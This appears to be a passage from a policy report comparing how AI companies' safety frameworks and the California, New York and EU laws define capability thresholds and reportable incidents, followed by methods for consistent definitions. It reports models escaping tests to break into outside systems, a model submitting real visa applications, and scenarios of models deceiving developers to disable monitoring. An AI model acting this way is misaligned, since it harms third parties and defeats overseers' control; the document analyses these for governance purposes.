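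Those reasons explain changing what happens at a threshold, but not why the threshold itself had to move. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were meant to make developers hurry. If a company has declared that training a model with some ability is unsafe without certain safeguards, it has to get the safeguards ready in time. A threshold that moves as models approach it puts less pressure on developers. In Anthropic's defence, the company had already begun voluntarily writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models, so some of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required went ahead anyway.

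The April rewording is closer to a real clarification. Readers had pointed out that "compress two years of progress into one" could refer to the progress or to the researchers' productivity, and Anthropic replied that it had meant progress. In the policy's example of the difference, the computing power used for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81×. If AI instead doubles the researchers' productivity, and this fully doubles progress on algorithms, they become nine times as efficient. Computing power still grows threefold, so the combined gain is 27×, or a year and a half of normal progress. The threshold would then be met on the productivity reading but not on Anthropic's.

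Anthropic wrote on its website that the April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it was a little more candid, acknowledging "some substantive changes" to better reflect the underlying intent. Both descriptions may be sincere, since Anthropic, unlike its readers, knew which reading it had in mind.

The July version dealt with the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. With the same numbers, a chip shortage might have cut the normal gain from 9× to 3×, and AI tools might have brought it back up to 9×. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, because the trend might simply continue. This is reasonable if acceleration is the only concern. But the recommendations attached to the threshold also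 address the possibility that AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. In the chip shortage, AI would be doing just as much of that research without crossing the threshold.

The heading "Automated R&D" adds to the difficulty because it covers both replacing researchers and speeding them up. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 overlooked that a model could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Showing that a model can't replace researchers is weak evidence about how much faster they work with it.

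All three changes in 2026 made the threshold harder to cross than it was under at least one reading of the previous text. That looks suspicious, though Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its own threshold counts somewhat against the suspicion. Mowshowitz called the latest wording "harder to parse but fine", but he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects developers to change or otherwise ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

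### Met by the company but not by its newest model

On 9 November, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day, it stated in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than the performance of its current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) notes both statements and explains how they can both be true. The policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it will "observe or expect", and the pace of progress refers to the company's research as a whole, not to any one model.

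The difference matters because other parts of the policy depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as a model that it concludes "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". When a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

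One reader could therefore argue that Anthropic has met the threshold, so the next risk report will cover highly capable models. Another could argue that the newest model has not met it, so there may be none to cover. The argument "the threshold is met, therefore this model is highly capable" fails the substitution test, since "met" refers to Anthropic's forecasts and "crosses" refers to a model. The policy didn't specify which reading applies, and Anthropic's website still listed the July version as the latest on 2 December. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It had already obtained outside reviews of its 2026 risk reports voluntarily, so the ambiguity may make little difference to the reviews, though it could matter more for the duty to delay.

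The measurements are too uncertain for small differences in wording to settle whether the models have crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August document, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further, estimating about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

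METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic defines acceleration relative to the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping significantly in 2025, METR's comparison would understate acceleration as Anthropic defines it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative.

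### Studies that compare the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements appear in the policies of 12 developers.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updates | 12 |
| How often to evaluate models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

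A count like this helps identify what a policy lacks, but it counts very different promises as the same element. Anthropic and Meta are among the eight with conditions for halting development. Since that count, Anthropic has dropped its general commitment to pause, keeping only a duty to delay in certain competitive situations, and Meta has removed the words "stop development" from its main sentence on critical risks. METR describes capability thresholds as levels of ability that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". All four developers' thresholds could fit that description, although they led to different conclusions about the invented test result.

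The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the large developers. Its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) found an emerging consensus on three kinds of danger to include in frameworks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The agreement was mostly on the names of these categories, and it didn't last long. Eight months later, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy, along with the references to cyber operations.

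The frameworks also group risks differently. The April 2026 version of Google's framework merged the domains of misalignment and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, while Anthropic keeps them apart. A table with one row per risk would have to list Google's merged domain twice. The April version also added a glossary, which should make the company's terms easier to understand.

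The Forum also describes thresholds as a way of deciding when a model needs more assessment, when it needs more safeguards, and when to pause or restrict development. "The model has crossed a threshold" could therefore mean that a team will run more tests or that the company will stop training.

### Is variety a good thing for now?

There are good reasons not to impose one set of thresholds yet. When Anthropic dropped its fixed list of tests in 2024, it said that such tests could miss new risks or set off alarms too early. It also judged that the science was not mature enough to determine how much margin to leave below a threshold. Williams and Freund likewise argue that the industry should not settle too soon on one approach.

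Even a shared, consistent definition of a risk threshold can let dangerous models through. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to measure, and everyone can apply them in the same way. But Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that better algorithms have made it possible to build high-risk systems with less computing power than people had expected.

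This is a strong argument for letting developers set different thresholds, but a much weaker one for letting them use the same terms without saying who gets the help, what the comparison is, and whether safeguards are on. Developers can state these details even while the science is immature. For example, a developer can be unsure whether a 20-point gain is dangerous and still state that it measured the gain against web search.

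Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on comparisons between companies. It has promised to delay when it is clearly ahead, and to match its competitors' safety measures if every competitor with highly capable models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. To apply either rule, it has to judge other companies' models by its own definition. OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement won't help much, because it depends on whether a model has an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" a skilled assistant. That tier measures researchers' productivity, which is the reading Anthropic ruled out in April.

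## Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents in legislation

Developers choose their own capability thresholds, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have defined which dangers and incidents their laws cover. The two American laws use almost the same wording. The EU's definitions differ enough that a developer might have to report an event to the EU but not to California, or the other way round.

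### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm and by its cause. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The developer's model would also have to contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

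- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk also has to be "foreseeable and material". Harm from information that was already public doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

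SB 53's threshold of fifty casualties is far below the thousands of deaths that Clymer's definition of catastrophe requires. A safety case that rules out only a catastrophe of that larger size therefore doesn't show that a model is free of catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The words "single incident" narrow the definition again. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

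Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The fine for not reporting, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### New York's shorter clock

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

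The main difference is the reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has.

Suppose a model causes an injury, engineers see convincing signs of it on 1 March, and the company finishes its inquiry on 20 March. In New York, the report is due by 4 March. In California, it is due by 16 March if the engineers "discovered" the incident when they saw the signs, but by 4 April if discovery means confirming it. A slow inquiry is less likely to delay the report under New York's wording. In both states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

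### "Systemic risk" and "serious incident" in the EU

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

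Providers of these models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for models. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
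- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers AI systems, but the reporting duty here falls on model providers, so the two don't match exactly. Those providers must report "without undue delay".

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Code added the cybersecurity category, which the Act's own definition doesn't mention. Most leading Western developers signed the Code but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

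| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Does it cover unreleased models? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

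Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the two EU dates differ because the duties for models began a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone. Amendments have since delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

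### One break-in under three laws

Suppose a large developer hires an evaluator to test the hacking ability of an unreleased model trained with 10^27 operations. Someone has left an internet connection open by mistake. The model uses it to break into a retailer's database and copy some customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the retailer spends $2 million on repairs.

SB 53 covers a frontier model even before release, because it defines "frontier model" by computing power. Giving a model to an evaluator doesn't count as "deploying" it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report at that point. But the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment, and the official reporting form must record whether an incident was connected with internal use.

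Whether the developer has to report the break-in therefore depends on the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that results in death or bodily injury | No. The model took customer records, and nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Almost certainly not. The damage is a five-hundredth of the threshold |
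| Loss of control of the model, causing death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not. Using an open connection deceives nobody |

In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report the break-in. It might have to if the model had hidden what it was doing from the developer's monitors. Tricking the retailer's staff wouldn't be enough, because the deception has to be "against the frontier developer".

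The exception for tests applies to only one of the four kinds of incident, the kind that involves deception, and it covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If "this behavior" means only deceiving the developer, the exception wouldn't cover a hacking exercise, which isn't designed to elicit that. Read more broadly, it would cover almost anything a model does in a test of its dangerous abilities. Under either reading, if the break-in had shut down a hospital and injured one patient, it could be reportable as a loss of control, even though it happened during a test.

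That would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define. The hospital would say that the developer had lost control of its model. The developer could answer that the model was doing its assigned task and that the network was at fault. As with "escape", the choice of words affects who looks responsible, but here it could also determine whether the developer has to report the injury to the state.

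SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" twice. Under the whistleblower section, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts even if it only damages property, but under the reporting section it counts only if someone is killed or hurt. An employee who read only the whistleblower section could sincerely believe that the company was breaking the law by not reporting a theft of weights that hurt nobody. The reporting section's narrower wording seems to have been added late. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes last-minute amendments that limited some critical safety incidents to those that cause actual harm.

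In New York, the answer would be the same from January 2027, unless the state adds to the list of reportable incidents. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can set additional reporting requirements by regulation.

Under the EU Act, the break-in is more likely to be reportable. The stolen records contain personal data, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so the theft may fall under the third item in the definition. If the company had held no personal data, reportability would depend on whether $2 million counts as "serious" harm to property. For a developer that signed the Code, a cyberattack by its model could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which requires a first report within five days.

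In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how "serious" an incident must be before a company has to report it.

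### Does the EU Act cover tests before release?

Even if the break-in is serious enough, the developer can argue that the EU Act doesn't apply to its model yet. When people speak of "the research exemption", they could mean any of three separate provisions.

| Provision | What it leaves out | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Models developed and put into service solely for scientific research | The purpose must be the only one |
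| Development before release | Research, testing and development before a model reaches the market | Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt |
| Definition of a general-purpose model | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | None stated |

A company that plans to sell its model will struggle to rely on the scientific exemption. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* stresses that research must be the sole purpose, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers not to assume that the Act does not apply to them. The other two provisions are more useful to a developer. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reads the definition of a general-purpose model together with those of "provider" and "placing on the market", and finds that the duties for models,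 including incident reporting, presuppose a model that is on the market. These duties may therefore not cover a model that breaks out during internal testing.

Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that several lawyers take the same view of the summer's incidents. Others disagree. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

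The text of the Act gives both sides some support. Its preamble says the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that nobody's rights are affected. An internal model that writes code for a company's products might fail the first condition, and one that steals customer records would probably fail the second.

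The Act has a limit for testing in "real-world conditions", which it defines as something people do on purpose, to gather data about how a system performs outside a laboratory or simulation. An exercise that the testers believed was sealed doesn't fit that definition well, even though a retailer's live database is part of the real world. AISI's test fits better, because the institute opened the internet connection deliberately.

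The exemption is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and weakest for one already on sale that an evaluator is testing again. A single incident can involve both kinds. The agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, and Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If the other model was already on the EU market, OpenAI might have had to report what that model did but not what the internal one did. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in, so this dispute didn't stop regulators from learning of it.

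### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission may soon have to take a position, because Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

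That theory might get around the exemption. Both companies sell other models in the EU and have to assess and reduce the systemic risks from those. If their tests leaked, the Commission could treat the leaks as evidence of how well they manage risk in general, whether or not the Act covered each test. The Commission's questions are broad enough for this. According to Constantin, the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, then asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

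News reports on the lab incidents use "investigation" in two senses. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was already investigating both companies. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Sending a company questions about an incident counts as investigating it in everyday English, but the Commission treats a formal investigation as a separate step, which it had not yet taken.

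### One framework for several laws

A developer that operates in all three places may want a single framework. This is easy for the American laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks those laws require as identical. The topics are the same, although California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

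Combining American and EU law is harder, because neither definition of a reportable incident includes everything in the other. The table's EU column applies when the Act covers the model and its developer follows the Code.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into an outside company, and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
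| A released chatbot contributes to one user's death | Reportable only if it involved a loss of control | Reportable |
| During ordinary work, a model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, but does no damage | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not a serious incident |

A developer that used only the American definition would overlook most of these four events in Europe. With only the EU definition, it would overlook the deceptive model in California, which is perhaps the most worrying of the four.

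Developers have a legal reason to prefer the narrower definition. SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer for not following its own framework. If the developer wrote the EU's wider definition into the framework it publishes in California, failing to report an incident to EU regulators could also violate California law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to promise only what SB 53 requires.

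That wouldn't release the company from its duties in Europe. But an engineer who finds a break-in will probably consult the company's procedure, not EU law. If the procedure covers "critical safety incidents" and nobody was hurt, the engineer may close the ticket, and the people who know EU law may never hear about it. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because both American laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

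The safer approach is to list each law's triggers and deadlines separately and have staff check all of them. Applying the widest definition and shortest deadline everywhere would be simpler, but regulators would receive many reports they hadn't asked for.

More definitions are coming. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), Illinois has passed a similar law that adds a yearly independent audit. At the federal level, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Officials were still designing the process in October. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

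### Flexible or precise terms

Hoefer also describes an incident that doesn't fit any of California's four kinds. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the matter itself. The incident involved much the same confusion between a test and the real world as the break-ins.

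The best argument for flexible terms is that a regulator can apply "serious incident" to events that nobody foresaw, whereas fixed definitions go out of date, as the advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations already leaves out many models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such models probably fall below the threshold, so SB 53 would only encourage their developers to report incidents, not require it.

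The argument for precise terms is that people need to know when they are breaking the law. OpenAI could reasonably have been unsure whether to report the RubyGems incident, and a company under pressure will tend to decide unclear cases in its own favour. Precise terms also let outsiders check a company's judgement. SB 53 directs Californian officials reviewing the definition of "frontier model" to consider whether a company can work out in advance if the law applies to it, and whether others can verify the answer.

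SB 53 sets rigid numerical thresholds but leaves "cyberattack" undefined, and one kind of incident depends on whether a model has "materially" increased a risk that nobody can measure well. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law only partially or vaguely matches the principles it was compared with. LaRoche adds that the state laws don't specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident. Without transcripts, nobody could later establish whether a model had deceived its developer.

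The more basic problem is that SB 53 defines harm precisely, but the most useful warnings are events that did little harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of SB 53, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad policies, and those who wait may leave people unprotected, so California lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose information that officials can check. The study cites models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases as examples of risks that are no longer hypothetical. Neither would normally count as a critical safety incident unless it caused an injury or enormous damage.

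Singer and colleagues say California must ensure the government receives enough information on "serious incidents". They presumably mean this in the ordinary sense, but it is also the EU's legal term, which covers more than California's term does. Better handling of the reports that arrive won't help with events that developers don't have to report. The authors know the subject from different roles, and since working on the study, one has joined the California office that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic.

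From January 2027, that office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A small number wouldn't show that there were few dangerous events, though readers may take it that way. That inference fails the substitution test because the count includes only incidents that injured someone, caused a catastrophe or involved a particular kind of deception. It could leave out every break-in of the summer of 2026.

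A definition of a reportable incident can be precise without requiring harm. "A model gains access to a computer that nobody authorised it to use" would cover the break-ins, and an engineer could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It would also cover some trivial events, which developers could report in batches. New York's office could probably add a requirement like this by regulation. California would need a new law, because its yearly review of definitions covers "frontier model" and the two terms for developers, but not "critical safety incident".

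## Methods for keeping definitions consistent, and the evidence for them

A precise definition of a reportable incident helps only if the engineer who finds a break-in and the official who reads the report understand it the same way. Engineers have several methods for achieving this. Most take fairly little effort, but each catches only some kinds of mismatch, and few have much evidence behind them.

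### Glossaries

In a controlled glossary, a project lists its terms, gives each one a single definition and limits who can change it. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a review of research on restricted ways of writing requirements, describes a version called a data dictionary. One design for security requirements lists each term with a description and the other terms it depends on.

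A glossary works well for finding undefined words and words everybody knows are ambiguous. It works less well for finding terminology drift, because people rarely look up a word they think they know.

The main drawback of a glossary is the time it takes to maintain. *Quality Engineering for Agile and DevOps on the Cloud and Edge* (2023) recommends keeping glossaries small and suggests spending three to five minutes of each daily meeting on a "negative glossary", apparently a list of terms that don't belong at the level of detail under discussion. For a team of ten, four minutes a day adds up to nearly 150 hours of staff time in a year of 220 working days.

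Some project glossaries define very little. *Generating and Visualizing Trace Link Explanations* (2022) used three project glossaries in research on explaining links between project documents. The one for a health records system defined 451 concepts and spelled out 352 acronyms. The one for a train control network defined 69 concepts and spelled out 44 acronyms. The third only spelled out 64 acronyms, which doesn't explain what the long names mean.

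The 2026 review assumes that with a data dictionary, all requirements engineers will understand each concept in the same way. The international standard for steering ships is a counterexample, because outsiders could not follow its glossary. A 2017 research plan, *The use of controlled vocabularies in requirements engineering activities*, proposed collecting the effects researchers had reported on quality, development time and bugs. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) found that the literature still lacked a systematic account of how to use specialists' knowledge in requirements work. Glossaries probably help, but figures for how many errors they prevent are hard to find.

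### Definitions that outsiders can understand

The study of the ship-steering standard tested a stricter kind of glossary, called a domain map. Developers and a specialist together define each specialised term in everyday words, or in other terms that can themselves be traced back to everyday words. Circular definitions are not allowed.

This work grew into a method called CLEAR (Cognitive Linguistic Elicitation and Representation). *Partial Reduction Paraphrase* (Wasson, 2004) describes CLEAR's technique for writing a single definition, which is to paraphrase the term in simpler ones. For example, the standard's "athwartships component of ship motion" might become "movement of the whole ship sideways".

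The method reveals a mismatch that an ordinary glossary misses, where a reader has a rough idea of a word and the specialist has a detailed one. Hanks and Knight (2002), in *An Experiment in Applying Linguistic Insight to Improve Requirements*, tested whether domain maps help people understand a specialist field and concluded that the maps "can be an effective tool" for passing on such knowledge more faithfully. This is the most relevant result for CLEAR because it concerns what readers understood, not just how good the definitions looked.

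The other evidence is about the definitions themselves. Wasson took concepts from industrial requirements documents and found that the new definitions avoided specific faults that other methods produced. In *A Case Study in Systematic Improvement of Language for Requirements* (2006), Wasson applied the approach to a medical device, and the results "compared favorably" with existing definitions. But a definition without these faults can still be wrong, as the one for "bearing" was. All three studies also come from the method's developers, who said at the start that the real test would be whether it reduced defects in industrial projects, and none of the studies tested this.

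The work of writing definitions limits how widely a team can use CLEAR. Even the short shipping extract needed more than 100 definitions, so a project would have to reserve the method for its most important terms. More formal methods also require training. *Engineering Requirements with Desiree* (2016) reports three controlled experiments in which students analysed requirements either with textbook techniques or with a framework built on a formal set of concepts. The framework helped only "with sufficient training".

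Berry proposed adding a "smart ignoramus" to the team, an intelligent person who is good with language, knows nothing about the field and isn't afraid to ask questions. The idea is based on Berry's own experience, but it costs little to try.

### Definitions attached to claims

A glossary gives a word one meaning throughout a project, but a claim in a safety case may depend on a narrower one. Hawkins handled this in the infusion pump example by putting the definition of "routine use" next to the claim containing the term. A reviewer can then apply the substitution test immediately and see whether the evidence is about the same kind of use.

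Defining a term in a note beside a claim is a good way to catch differences in scope, such as use in hospital and use at home. The notes make diagrams more crowded, and Graydon's work on context suggests that readers may disagree about how a note affects the claim. Writing the definition into the claim is safer where there is room. Support for the notes comes from worked examples and engineering practice, and there seems to be no experiment comparing safety cases with and without such definitions.

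An attached definition can also go out of date. A team could use version control to record every change to its definitions, as programmers do with code. It could then link each definition to the claims that use it and review those claims again whenever the definition changes.

*ROOT* (2024) presents a tool with some of the features needed to keep definitions consistent. It looks for terms that a project's vocabulary doesn't define and links the defined ones to the documents that mention them. In a demonstration with four requirements and two defined terms, it flagged the word "system" as undefined, which a human reviewer might well have missed. A team could use the links to find which documents to recheck after a definition changes, but a demonstration this small can't show whether people would do so.

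If false alarms are frequent, reviewers may start approving claims without reading them. For example, correcting "bearing" in the shipping extract would have reopened the definitions of 38 other terms, including some that the mistake had not affected.

Version control also works only if people record their changes, which the GM engineer who kept the old part number did not do.

### Automatic unit checks

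A computer can enforce units more strictly than other definitions. In the programming language F#, for example, a programmer can mark one number as newton-seconds and another as pound-force seconds. If the program adds them without converting one first, the compiler reports an error. Programmers can also define their own units. If they labeled the AI safeguard's 1% as "failures per request", the compiler would reject it in a calculation that requires "failures per user".

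This protection usually ends when data leaves the program. F# discards the units after checking the code, so its output files contain bare numbers unless the programmer adds labels. The error that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter was in a file of that kind. Unit checks also can't distinguish quantities that have the same unit, such as the probability that a pump fails in hospital and the probability that it fails at home.

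Marking every number with its unit takes time, which discourages programmers. In 2017 John-Paul Ore, Carrick Detweiler and Sebastian Elbaum reported a tool that avoids most of this work in robot software, much of which uses shared libraries with known units. The tool worked out the other units from these and looked for contradictions. It found inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source systems, and 87% of its high-confidence warnings were correct. This is stronger evidence than most of the other methods have, although an inconsistency in the code doesn't always make a robot misbehave.

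### Read-back

Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch a number they misheard. But repeating the words doesn't show whether both people mean the same thing by them. A hydraulics technician can repeat "close it" correctly and still do the opposite of what an electrician wanted. To reveal the difference, the technician would have to restate the instruction in other words, such as "I'll turn the handle until the flow stops".

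Hospitals have tried something similar with I-PASS, a routine for handing over patients between junior doctors that ends with the incoming doctor summarising what the other one said. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, after nine hospitals introduced it. The spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, much the same as before. However, the hospitals introduced training and a written handover document at the same time, so the study can't show how much the summaries contributed.

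Reviewers can also restate a document on paper. *System and Software Requirements Validation through Inspections* notes that reading inspections find less in ordinary-language requirements than in code. It explores having reviewers extract a document's concepts and the relationships between them, instead of only looking for defects. A project could compare two reviewers' lists of concepts to see where they differ.

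Read-back may also bring out knowledge that nobody thought to write down. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, studied 34 interviews between customers and the analysts who write requirements. They found that ambiguity was often useful because analysts who noticed it asked questions and learned things the customer had left unsaid. Read-back extends this benefit to ambiguities the listener hasn't noticed, as long as the speaker notices that the summary is wrong.

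### Tests that cross the boundary

Two teams can also find a mismatch in their definitions without discussing them, by comparing the results they get from the same input. Suppose the subcontractor and the developer both calculate the AI safeguard's failure rate from one set of conversations, each containing 20 dangerous requests. The subcontractor counts the share of requests on which the safeguard fails, and the developer counts the share of conversations with at least one failure. If failures are independent and the subcontractor gets about 1%, the developer will get about 18%, a gap that will lead both teams to check what they measured.

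Lutz's study of errors found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo offers some support. Such tests catch misunderstandings between teams, but late, when corrections are expensive. The study can't show how many errors the tests missed.

When a term is a label such as "hazardous", two teams have nothing to run, but they can separately sort the same ten invented failures into severity categories and compare their answers, much as Shaw and Gaines did with the geographers. This takes perhaps an hour and would also show which team is more lenient.

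A boundary test does not help if both teams share the same mistake, and it covers only what the teams decide to test. Anthropic's new rules for evaluators combine clearer wording in the prompts with one such test, a check for internet access before every evaluation.

### Vocabularies from standards bodies

Negotiating definitions separately with every partner takes a lot of work, so it would be easier if everyone used the same published ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) both publish vocabularies. The IEC's vocabulary, IEC 60050, is free to read online.

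Standards bodies sometimes define the same term differently in different standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk in terms of harm, but ISO 31000, the risk management standard, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good. The possibility of missing a sales target is a risk under ISO 31000 but not necessarily under Guide 51. The phrase "risk as defined by ISO" is therefore ambiguous in a safety case.

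Official definitions can also have faults. In *Editorial to the 2024 Winter Issue* of a journal for safety engineers, Spriggs (2024) reports that Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, has developed principles for analysing concepts and applied them to definitions from IEC 60050.

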